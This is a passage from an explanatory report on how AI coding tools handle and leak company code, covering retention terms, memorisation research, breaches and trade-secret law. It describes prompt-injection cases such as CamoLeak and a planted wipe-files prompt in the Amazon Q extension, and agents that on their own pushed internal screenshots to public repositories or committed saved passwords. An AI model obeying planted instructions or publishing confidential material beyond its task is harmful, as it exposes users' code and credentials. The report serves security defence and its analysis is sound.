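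Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, stopped offering Fable to customers through its platform. It wanted a zero data retention (ZDR) guarantee that Anthropic could not later revoke. It obtained access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under ZDR and gave its customers a guide to negotiating such terms. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton banned Fable from work involving its proprietary cybersecurity software.

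An unnamed American utility took a similar approach to Nvidia's. It abandoned a test of Fable for core electricity infrastructure because Anthropic would not offer irrevocable ZDR, but kept using Anthropic's products in finance and human resources. This approach seems sensible, provided that employees can tell which work is sensitive and the tool gives them a convenient alternative.

The announcement of EFS did not settle the matter, partly because these customers wanted an irrevocable promise. They had learned in June that a vendor could keep ZDR for existing models and refuse it for the next one. Companies in this industry replace their models every few months, so a guarantee that covers only the current model may not be worth much. But a vendor that promised never to store anything from any future model would give up a safety measure before it knew what the model could do.

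None of these accounts shows that Anthropic or OpenAI trained on a business customer's code without permission. Anthropic says it has never done so and never will, and OpenAI says it does not train on such data unless the customer opts in. The customers were responding to a loss of control, and they had no obvious way to verify these assurances.

### Metadata

Promises about code might not cover metadata, which is information about how a service is used rather than what a prompt contains. Metadata might include when a developer sent a request, which model processed it and how long the task took. Both OpenAI and Anthropic collect metadata from business customers.

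OpenAI told reporters that it uses this information "to better understand how our services are used", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. But Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the company used some metadata to improve its models, including one that had recently worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. These two statements may be compatible, since improving a model need not mean training it directly on the data, but they leave customers unsure what OpenAI does with the information. Anthropic said that it aggregates and anonymises its usage data and does not train models on metadata.

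Vendors may also draw the line between content and metadata in unexpected places. OpenAI's API documentation classes "structured output schema" as system data, not customer content, when setting out where data may be stored. A schema is the developer's description of the format that the model's answer should take. If it contains fields called fraud_score and days_since_last_claim, it reveals something about how an insurer judges its customers. A company that wants to protect such details needs a contract that defines metadata and bars the vendor from training on prompts.

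### When a court orders the vendor to keep data

A court may order a vendor to keep data that it has promised to delete. On 13 May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. News publishers wanted the output as possible evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles.

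The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers whose requests went through ZDR services. Team was a business plan, so having a business subscription did not by itself exempt a company. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data.

OpenAI's obligation to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The company resumed its normal deletion practices, but said it would still hold limited data from April to September. A developer who pasted company code into ChatGPT in June and deleted the conversation the same day could not assume the code was gone by autumn.

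Preserving data does not mean publishing it or handing all of it to the other side, but the order still gave companies a practical reason to prefer ZDR to a promise of quick deletion, because a vendor cannot preserve a prompt it no longer has. This advantage is less clear when the customer holds the logs under EFS or Private Safety Processing. The vendor may have no copy, but the customer has 30 days of prompts that a court might demand from it directly. The Batch notes that neither company had addressed whether a lawsuit against the AI company could also reach those records.

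### When the vendor changes hands

In 2026, SpaceX bought Cursor and by early December had renamed it Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build*. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models and had already used that name for the assistant that Antipov reported was uploading whole repositories. Cursor may not have adopted that assistant's data practices, but its customers have good reason to reread the terms.

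A sale does not normally cancel a vendor's contracts. If the buyer acquires the whole company, the company remains bound by them. If the buyer acquires only the product and its assets, it usually has to take over the contracts or make new ones. A business customer with a fixed-term agreement can therefore often rely on the old terms until renewal, while an individual on a personal plan may receive new terms after a short notice period.

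American regulators have also treated a company's privacy promises as binding after the company is sold. In 2014, when Facebook was buying WhatsApp, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission wrote that WhatsApp would have to keep its promises and get users' consent before using data it had already collected in ways that broke them. Under its new owner, WhatsApp still changed its terms two years later and began sharing some account information with Facebook.

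A contract can permit more after the vendor is sold, even if its wording stays the same. GitHub, for example, may share interaction data with affiliates such as Microsoft but will not share it with outside model providers. If Cursor's contract with a customer draws the same distinction, xAI would have been an outside model provider before the purchase and an affiliate afterwards. A clause that forbids sharing code with "third parties" might then no longer keep the code from xAI, which trains its own models, but a clause that forbids anyone from training on the code would still apply.

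A change of ownership exposes stored code to more risk than code the vendor never kept. SpaceX could not acquire a prompt that Cursor had deleted before the sale, but a prompt kept for a cloud agent or, with Privacy Mode off, for training could pass to the new owner, along with any obligations attached to it. Before renewing, a customer would need to find out what Cursor still held, which promises covered it, and whether the new owner had confirmed them in writing.

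## Could one company's code appear in another company's suggestions?

It could, if a vendor kept the first company's code and trained a model on it, the model memorised that code, and a prompt from a developer at the second company caused the model to reproduce it. The table shows what can prevent each step.

| Step | What can break it | When that protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor stores the code | Zero data retention (ZDR) | The developer uses a feature or model that ZDR does not cover |
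| The vendor trains on it | A contract that forbids training | An employee uses a personal plan with training switched on |
| The model memorises it | The code is rare in the training data | The tool sent the same code many times and the vendor did not remove the copies |
| Another user's prompt draws it out | Nobody else types anything close to the original context | Someone knows how the original file begins |

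On a business plan, the ban on training normally prevents one company's code from appearing in another's suggestions. On a personal plan with training switched on, the employer's code stays out of them only if the model does not memorise it or nobody types a prompt that reproduces it, and no contract guarantees either. A public-code filter doesn't help, because it compares suggestions with public code and the employer's code is private.

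### What counts as memorisation

During training, a model mostly learns general patterns, such as the usual way to open a file, but it may also memorize a particular source file well enough to continue it exactly.

Researchers test whether a model reproduces its training data by giving it the start of a passage from that data and checking whether it produces the rest. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) use a common definition. A passage is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, while always picking the most probable next token, outputs the passage when given *k* tokens that come directly before it in the training data.

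Memorisation is harder to test for in code because so much code is predictable. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "range(10", which any competent model will finish with a closing bracket whether or not it has seen that line before. The paper therefore counts a passage as memorised only if the model reproduces it and a control model that never trained on it does not. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises studies that skip such precautions and count very short sequences, or use prompts that give away the answer. It also says it is a mistake to dismiss extraction as evidence of memorisation just because models sometimes produce real text that they never saw word for word.

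A model is more likely to memorise a passage that occurs many times in its training data, and larger models usually memorise more. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (2026) notes that memorised text may appear in the output when the prompt closely matches the original context.

The risk also depends on the kind of code. Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, found that models memorised dictionaries, which are lists of fixed values, more often than ordinary program logic. They suggest this is because such lists contain little pattern to generalise from. This is a concern for companies because tables of prices or machine settings are this kind of code.

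### The experiments of 2023

In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether completion tools would reveal credentials. They removed credentials from code on GitHub and asked six tools to fill the gaps, using 900 prompts. Copilot suggested 2,702 plausible credentials. The researchers found 200 of these on GitHub, and 103 were identical to the ones they had removed. Two keys worked, but both were samples from the public documentation of the payments company Stripe. The experiment showed that a commercial tool could reproduce specific strings from public code, but not that Copilot had given anyone access to a private account. Most of the plausible credentials may have been invented strings in the right format.

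Al-Kaswan and colleagues reported a higher figure, recovering 47% of their samples from CodeGen-Mono-16B, an open model with 16 billion parameters. They took passages only from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub, and kept only those that a smaller CodeGen model could already complete from a 100-token prompt. They then halved the prompt and tested 1,000 of these passages on a range of models. They recovered 10% from the smallest CodeGen-Mono model, which has 350 million parameters. The experiment is good evidence that memorisation grows with model size, but because the passages were selected this way, the 47% is not an estimate of how much of its training data, or of ordinary code, the larger model memorised.

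### Newer measurements

Salerno and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of a company whose code is new to a model. They further trained StarCoder2, an open code model, on 20,000 public Java files with copyleft licences. StarCoder2's developers had excluded code with such licences from its original training data. The researchers then gave the model 100 tokens from a file and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. These are the results for the largest version, with 15 billion parameters, after three passes through the files.

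| Copies of the passage in the new data | Exact matches before training on it | Exact matches afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% |

The "before" column matters because the model could already complete some passages, either because Java is repetitive or because similar code was in its earlier training data. The extra training raised the share of exact matches by about five percentage points for passages that occurred once and by almost 28 points for passages that occurred twice. Longer prompts also raised the share, which reached 89% for the most repeated passages with a 250-token prompt.

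Repetition in the training data affects some models more than others. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) tested models on general text rather than code. An open model called Comma correctly continued 0.9% of sequences that occurred once in its training data and 48.5% of those that occurred ten or more times, though the second group had only 26 prompts. For another open model, OLMo 3, the figures were 0.2% and 2.8%.

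All these tests look for matching text, but a competitor could benefit from a company's method even if every variable had a new name. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for functions that behave like the original but are written differently. The researchers selected functions with meaningful logic, such as fixed business rules, and compared versions of open models from before and after training on those functions. Each model received a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the preceding code. A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorised if the text differed from the original and at least 80% of the results agreed for the later model but not for the earlier one.

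This happened for 0.3–3.4% of functions, depending on the model and programming language. The models also reproduced 0.3–1.0% of functions nearly word for word. One original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model put the same values into differently organised code, while the earlier model produced unrelated logic. For the largest model, comparing text alone missed 92% of the functions that the agent's tests had flagged.

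These percentages are low, but a company may have many functions. If a model memorised 1% of 20,000 functions, someone with the right prompts could extract 200 of them. The rates may be somewhat too high, because the later models had also trained on other code, and some matches could reflect better programming skill rather than memorisation. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is hard to avoid without training a separate control model for every function.

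### Is private code safer than public code?

None of these extraction experiments used code from a vendor's customers, so it takes some judgement to apply them to private code.

In some ways these experiments overstate the risk. Programmers copy open-source code from project to project, while a private function may exist in only one repository. The researchers also gave each model the exact context from the original file, which a developer at another company would rarely type by accident, especially if the code is unusual. Common code is easier to extract but seldom worth protecting, while a distinctive pricing algorithm probably sits among names and comments that no outsider would write. A former employee who remembers how the file begins is a more plausible threat.

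However, private code that exists in only one place may appear more than once in the training data, because coding tools keep resending the same text. In the earlier example of inline completion, the tool sent 40 times as much text in a month as the files contained. If a vendor trained on those prompts without removing duplicates, the code could appear as often as the most widely copied public code.

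Removing exact copies would not fully solve this, because the developer keeps editing the function. Meeus and colleagues searched the training data for code with a similar meaning but different wording. Python functions that the largest model reproduced in rewritten form had 83 such variants on average, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. A month of successive drafts could form a similar set of variants. Commercial models are also probably much larger than the ones in these experiments, so they would tend to memorise more.

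The training method may matter as much as the data. When Pappu and colleagues at Google trained a small Gemini model directly on synthetic Python examples, it memorised 17.6% of them. They also used the examples only to train a reward model, a separate program that scores suggestions, and then trained the code model to earn high scores. The code model trained this way memorised 0.9% of the examples. A vendor could use records of accepted and rejected suggestions in either way, and a customer who reads only the word "train" in the terms cannot tell which.

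### Can a company find out whether a model trained on its code?

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular piece of code was in a model's training data, usually from how confidently the model predicts it. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) explains that a model should predict code from its training data more confidently than code it has not seen.

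The person running the test must already have the code, so a successful attack doesn't give them a program they lacked. It can still reveal something sensitive, such as a company's use of a function with a known security flaw. The code's owner could also use the test to check whether a vendor had kept its promise not to train on the code.

In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues at JetBrains (2026) tested this on private code. They trained the company's Mellum model further on JetBrains' internal repositories, for research only. Their attack achieved an AUC of 0.901, which means that, given one piece of code from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would pick out the training example about 90% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

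They then trained a second version with differential privacy, a method that limits the influence of each training example and adds random noise. The AUC fell to 0.606, with little loss in suggestion quality. This is promising, but the private version trained on only 80,000 examples, compared with 8 million for the ordinary one, so the method may not account for the whole drop.

The mathematical guarantee was also very weak. Under differential privacy, including or leaving out one example can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance for failure. The researchers used an ε of about 30, which permits a factor of roughly ten trillion. The case for using this version therefore depends on how well it resisted the attack they tried, and a better attack might do more damage.

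Commercial tools would be much harder for a customer to test. The JetBrains attack needed the model's confidence scores and access to the version from before the private training, whereas a developer using a completion tool normally sees only the suggestion. Some other attacks train a local imitation of the target model, but *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) notes that imitating a large commercial model is expensive and that small imitations often behave differently. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) also cites earlier work that found too little memorisation to identify whole documents reliably and proposed planting distinctive "copyright traps" in documents in advance. A company could plant such traps in its code, but failing to detect them later would not prove that the vendor had left the code out of training.

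### Models trained on a company's own code

Some companies have a model trained further on their own repositories so that it suggests their internal libraries and follows their style. The high rates that Salerno and colleagues found apply quite directly to these models, but everyone who receives the suggestions should work for the company that owns the code.

The main danger is then that code leaks between people inside the company. A contractor who cannot open the fraud-detection repository might still see parts of it in suggestions if the model was trained on it. The company can avoid this by training the model only on code that all its users may read.

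A company's code could reach other customers if the vendor reused the model trained on it or mixed that model into a shared one. The technique that JetBrains used leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional parameters, which a vendor could keep separate for each customer. A contract can require the vendor to keep these parameters separate and delete them when the service ends.

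### Amazon's warning

People who believe that a leak between companies has already happened often point to Amazon. Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (January 2023) reported that a senior company lawyer had told employees in an internal Slack channel not to give ChatGPT confidential information, including code they were working on. She warned that OpenAI might train on it, and added, "I've already seen instances where its output closely matches existing material".

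The message is evidence that an informed person at Amazon noticed a resemblance and took it seriously. But the report included no example of the output or of the internal material it resembled, and Amazon did not respond to a request for comment. Without both texts, nobody outside the company can tell whether they shared a distinctive passage or just contained the same solution to a common problem.

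The report also did not establish a cause. ChatGPT might have reproduced something that Amazon had published or that someone had posted online years before. Employees' prompts are a less likely source because of the timing. ChatGPT had launched in late November 2022, and the Slack discussion took place the month before the report appeared, so OpenAI would have had to collect the prompts, train on them and release the new model within weeks. The lawyer said only that training might affect a "further iteration" of ChatGPT. Her warning was sensible, but it does not confirm a leak.

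### Has it happened between business customers?

Neither the Amazon report nor the accounts of the Samsung incident confirm that one business customer's private code reached another through a trained model. The experiments show that such a leak is possible, but they were not designed to find real cases.

These sources report no confirmed case, but this is only modestly reassuring because such a leak would be hard to notice. The developer who received the code would probably not recognise it, and the company that owned it would not see the suggestion. Anyone who did spot a match would still have to rule out a public copy, a former employee and coincidence as explanations. The vendor is best placed to investigate because it can search its training data, but it has little incentive to publicise what it finds.

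A software fault can also expose one customer's data to another, even if no model was trained on it. A server might attach a reply to the wrong session, or a cache, which stores recent results for reuse, might return them to the wrong person. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

A fault that mixes up sessions can expose text that another user typed moments earlier, whatever the recipient asked, and it stops when the vendor fixes the bug. Memorised code would typically surface months after the original prompt, in reply to similar code, and could keep appearing until the vendor changed or withdrew the model. A ban on training does not prevent session mix-ups. Zero data retention (ZDR) reduces the amount of stored data that a fault could expose, but the vendor's servers must still hold each prompt while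 they answer it.

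## How have code and credentials leaked through these tools?

In most of the leaks documented in 2025 and 2026, people obtained files, prompts and passwords directly rather than through model training, although models can reproduce credentials they have memorised. Attackers planted instructions in material that a tool reads, tampered with extensions and packages, or broke into vendors and their suppliers. Agents also published company material by mistake.

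The table separates weaknesses that researchers demonstrated from losses that occurred.

| Route | What researchers demonstrated | What got out |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Copilot Chat could reveal private code | No reported victims of that flaw |
| Tampered extension or package | Two AI extensions sent users' code to outside servers | About 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories |
| Breach at a vendor or supplier | A free Lovable account could open other users' projects | Records of Cursor's coding agents, and some of Cursor's own code |
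| Publication by mistake | An agent repeated the mistake in a lab test | More than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations |

### Planted instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text in the same prompt, and it can confuse the two. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in something the model will read, such as a source file or a pull request (a proposed change that colleagues review before it becomes part of the project).

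Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a flaw that one of the firm's researchers found in GitHub's Copilot Chat in June 2025. The researcher wrote instructions in the description of a pull request and hid them from human readers. When a developer asked Copilot to explain the pull request, it read the hidden text too. Copilot had the same access as that developer, so it could open private repositories that the attacker could not. The attacker could then extract the data through the chat's ability to display images.

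In the demonstrations, the researcher extracted the description of an unpatched security flaw from a private project. He also got Copilot to search the target's entire code base for an Amazon cloud key and send back the result. The Copilot flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, but Legit Security reported no victims, and the private repository it showed was its own. By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed the problem by turning off images in Copilot Chat. This blocked the route used to send data out, but it would not by itself stop a model from following planted instructions.

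Some project files can change a tool's behaviour without deceiving the model. Claude Code reads shared settings from the project folder so that everyone on a team gets the same configuration, and anyone who can edit the project can edit those settings. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* showed that malicious settings could run commands on a developer's machine and expose the developer's API key. A company that lets its agents open repositories from strangers should therefore treat those repositories much as it would treat programs from strangers.

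### Tampered extensions and packages

Developers usually install a coding tool as an editor extension, and many extensions update automatically. If an attacker gets code into an official update, the vendor delivers it to customers who already trust the product.

In July 2025, an attacker used an access token to add code to the public repository for Amazon's coding assistant extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), Amazon had given the token broader permissions than it should have had, and Amazon's release process included the attacker's code in version 1.84.0. The code contained a prompt telling the assistant to wipe users' local files and disrupt their Amazon cloud systems (Fortune, 2025). The tampered version passed Amazon's checks and remained available for two days.

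A syntax error prevented the malicious code from running, and Amazon found no changes to customers' systems. The company replaced the token and released a clean version. The attacker reportedly wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" without doing real damage. The planted prompt was meant to destroy data rather than leak it, but an attacker with the same access could have asked the assistant to collect credentials.

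Other extensions take code by design. Gallagher's *Two VS Code AI Extensions Just Got Caught Stealing Code* describes two AI assistants that the security firm Koi caught sending source code to servers in China. One had 1.35 million installs and the other 150,000. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, which summarised Koi's findings in February 2026, the extensions could take up to 50 files at a time. Both also worked as coding assistants, so users had little reason to suspect them. ZCode's users similarly had no obvious sign of its background uploads. The install counts do not show how many companies lost code, since one developer can install an extension on several machines or use it only for hobby projects.

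The clearest confirmed theft came through Nx Console, an extension that is not an AI assistant but helps developers use Nx, a tool for building large projects. On 18 May 2026, GitHub detected an intruder who had got in through a tampered version of the extension on an employee's computer. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026), the attacker copied about 3,800 internal repositories containing proprietary code and configuration data. Nx had also been targeted in August 2025, when attackers published tampered Nx packages that searched developers' machines for credentials, partly by giving instructions to AI tools already installed there.

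A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers add to their own programs. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that began in November 2025 and spread malware through packages. On 6,943 compromised machines, it found 33,185 different credentials, many of them in several places. About 59% of the machines were automated systems that build and test software. An agent running on such a machine may be able to read many of the same credentials.

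One stolen credential can expose a company's private code. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported that someone used an access token linked to an attack on the TanStack packages to copy about 170 private repositories from the security company CrowdSec. The token belonged to a former employee's account.

### Breaches at vendors and their suppliers

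In autumn 2026, a breach at Fireworks AI, a hosting company that supplies Cursor, spread to Cursor and then threatened Cursor's users. Fireworks also serves Copilot's Free and Student users. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered unauthorised use of its internal credentials on 6 October. Cursor later traced its own breach to a key it had issued to Fireworks.

The key gave access to a store of coding-agent traces (records of an agent's work), some of which still contained credentials. *Cursor victime d'une cyberattaque* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that the attacker then reached several of Cursor's internal tools and source code repositories. *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l'origine d'une cyberattaque* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) adds that the attacker accessed customer data.

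On 29 October, the attacker used another stolen credential to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. The copy was available for about eleven hours and tried to install a back door that would give the attacker remote access to the developer's computer. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that up to 5,000 developers may have received it. This figure does not show how many back doors worked.

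The Cursor case shows why records of agents' work need as much protection as source code, because a password an agent reads can end up in a log that another company can access. Restricting what the supplier's key could open, or removing credentials from the records before storing them, might have stopped the attacker from going further. David reports that the Fireworks breach also exposed driver's licence data at Uber and AI chat transcripts at Notion, so the damage extended beyond coding tools.

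Attackers have also stolen prompts directly from companies that run models. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (November 2026) reported thefts at three hosting firms. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers, dropped all three and removed 125 connection points from its list of those eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). ZDR offers little protection against an intruder who copies prompts as they arrive.

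A vendor may also hold the API keys that its customers use to pay for models. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reported that a breach at the coding-tool vendor OpenCode might have exposed such keys for 1.4% of its users, who received notices to revoke them. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that hackers have been harvesting AI access tokens for "LLM-jacking", which means running models on someone else's account. The victim may first learn of the theft from an unexpected bill.

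On 20 April 2026, a security researcher reported that anyone with a new free account at Lovable, a Swedish service that builds apps from written descriptions, could open another user's source code, database credentials, AI chats and customer data. Breached.company (2026) attributed this to a missing permission check. The researcher said the problem affected every project created before November 2025. This was a serious exposure, but strangers may not have read every vulnerable project.

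### Screenshots in public repositories

Agents can also publish confidential material while trying to finish an ordinary task. In September 2026, Markovic reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* on a case that researchers at Glow Labs called PixelLeak. The researchers found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in more than 900 public repositories. The images included customer billing records and unreleased features.

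The leaks began when developers asked agents to prove that a change to a screen worked, and the agents took screenshots for the pull request. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through the browser, but the agents worked from the command line, so some of them put the images in a public repository and linked to them.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted a utility company's billing records there. The security team missed it because the agent ran on the employee's laptop and the repository was outside the company's GitHub organisation. The manufacturer's images were still online when Glow Labs contacted the company. In 93% of the cases, the repositories were under employees' own usernames.

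About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Agents at several large organisations found the tool themselves. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings within a week. A human would probably have made this mistake once or twice before a colleague noticed.

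Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour by asking Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, to work on a test version of Minesweeper. The agent could not attach images from the private repository, so it created a public one. This supports the researchers' explanation, though a single test cannot show how often agents do this. Glow Labs began notifying organisations on 9 September and recommended that security teams control agents' settings and prevent them from working unattended. Anyone who knew where to look could have viewed the images, but it is not known whether anyone misused them.

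### Passwords in a settings file

In November 2026, the software security company Apiiro reported another kind of accidental publication. When a developer asks Claude Code to check a test database, it may propose a command that contains the database password. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code may save the whole command in a settings file in the project folder. Anyone who later publishes the project with that file also publishes the password.

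The Hacker News' *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November and found 104,185 copies of the file. Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) contained at least one credential, and together they held 1,379 different credentials. More than a third of the credentials gave direct access to a database. The owners included 63 organisations. The credentials included a database vendor's administrator key and the owner password for a database of medical records.

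Apiiro counted a string as a credential if it either matched a known key format or appeared beside a public server's address, and an AI reviewer agreed. It did not test whether the credentials worked, but one company it notified confirmed that its key was live. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, gives a larger total of 2,539 credentials in 1,994 repositories, which also covers older versions of the file, shared settings and saved agent transcripts.

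Claude Code configures Git to ignore the file to keep it private, but this setting applies only on that developer's computer and has no effect if Git is already tracking the file. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit (a saved set of changes) that altered the file listed Claude as a co-author. Apiiro infers that the agent itself often adds the file to the project.

The risk grows as developers approve more commands. *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one in ten files larger than 8 KB contained a credential, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro examined 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved full commands in a project file by default, so the leak seems more like the result of a design choice that Anthropic could change than an unavoidable result of using agents.

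Users had reported related problems since August 2025, but those reports closed automatically after 60 days without activity, according to IT之家's *官方正在修复：Claude Code被爆把密码写进项目文件* (2026). On 7 November 2026, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team said the team was looking into ways to prevent the leaks. He recommended scanning tools and said the team was considering building one into the product. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) had warned in April that existing scanners often miss credentials inside approved commands, so such tools may need adjustment.

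After the file is deleted, earlier versions remain in the project's history and in forks, which are other users' copies. Apiiro found 734 more credentials in older versions. It advises companies to replace every credential the file has ever held before they clean up the repository.

### Do AI-assisted developers leak more credentials?

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits grew faster, by 43%, so the number of credentials per commit fell by about 6%. GitGuardian sells software that finds exposed credentials, so it has a commercial interest in the size of this problem, but its scans are useful because they cover so much code.

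GitGuardian reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits that name Claude Code as a co-author, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. The 1.5% figure closely matches the total number of credentials leaked divided by the total number of commits (28.65 million / 1.94 billion, or 1.48%), so the percentages seem to count credentials per hundred commits. If so, a single commit containing ten passwords would count ten times.

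This comparison does not show that Claude Code doubles a developer's risk, because its users may have less experience, make larger commits or build more programs that need keys for AI services. GitGuardian itself cautions that developers still decide what to accept and publish. A better test would give the same developers similar tasks with and without the tool, and adjust for the amount of code they wrote.

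The public figures also leave out most company code. GitGuardian found that internal repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain credentials. Employees use coding tools in these internal repositories, so a tool could send credentials to a vendor even if the company publishes none of its code. Many of those credentials would still work, since more than 64% of the credentials GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 remained valid in January 2026.

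### Why incident counts do not give a leak rate

Incident counts can mix demonstrations with actual losses. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) classified CamoLeak as an "AI Incident" on the grounds that it had led to a "security breach risk". That may be reasonable for a monitor that tracks harmful uses of AI, but a company that counts such entries as thefts will overestimate its losses. Incident counts also miss undetected and undisclosed thefts.

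To calculate a leak rate, researchers also need the number of cases in which a leak could have happened, which some scans provide. The security firm Lakera, which describes its scan in *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys*, searched about 46,500 packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. TechTalks reports that 428 of them, or 0.9%, included Claude Code's settings file. Legit Security found the same file in almost 1% of 154,420 editor extensions.

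Of the files Lakera found, 33 contained live credentials, or about one in 13. This is seven times Apiiro's share, perhaps because developers who publish packages use the tool more heavily, or because the two firms defined credentials differently. Neither figure measures the chance that a particular company will leak a password, because both scans started with files that were already public, and most companies try not to publish their settings files.

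PixelLeak has no comparable denominator, so the 300 organisations could be a large or a tiny share of those whose agents handle screenshots. To estimate the risk for one company, Glow Labs would need to know how many screenshot tasks agents carried out over the same period, including those in which they kept the images private.

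## Does sending code to a vendor weaken trade-secret protection?

In the United States, a company may lose trade-secret protection for its source code by giving it to someone who has no duty to keep it confidential, even if the code never reaches a competitor. Sharing code with a vendor that has accepted such a duty usually preserves that protection, so the contract matters more than whether the code leaves the company's machines. Courts have only begun to apply these rules to AI services, and most of their rulings concern legal documents, not source code.

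### The legal tests

The US federal definition of a trade secret, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), expressly covers programs and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

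Article 2(1) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) defines a trade secret by much the same elements. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret. The UK uses the same definition.

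A program can be secret even if most of its parts are public. The directive protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of components, so a pricing engine built from open-source libraries can qualify for protection as a combination. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026) reports a similar American ruling. In September 2026, a California federal court found that a cybersecurity firm's system for collecting and analysing data could plausibly be a trade secret. Code that runs in a customer's web browser is much harder to protect, because the customer can read it and American law does not treat reverse engineering as improper.

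The economic value of a secret depends on what a competitor would gain from learning it. A standard login form is worth little as a secret, while a bank's rules for detecting fraud may be worth a lot. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) points out that AI may reduce the value of some code, since competitors can use AI to replicate or reverse engineer what a company has built. If a coding agent can write an equivalent function in five minutes, hiding the original gives its owner little advantage. Machine settings that took years of testing to find should hold their value better.

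The measures a company takes to protect a trade secret must be reasonable but need not be perfect. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a software case in which a U.S. federal appeals court accepted that requiring employees to sign confidentiality agreements could be enough. The ruling came at an early stage and only let the lawsuit continue, so the owner might have to show more at trial. In Europe, Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive* reported little case law on which steps are reasonable. A company's internal rules on AI tools can serve as evidence of reasonable measures under U.S. or EU law.

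### Does disclosure to an AI service end protection?

The argument that sending code to a vendor weakens trade-secret protection rests on the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given research data to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides, and sued over a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it when assessing other companies' applications. The Court held that a trade secret can be property, but that an owner who reveals it to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information" loses the property right.

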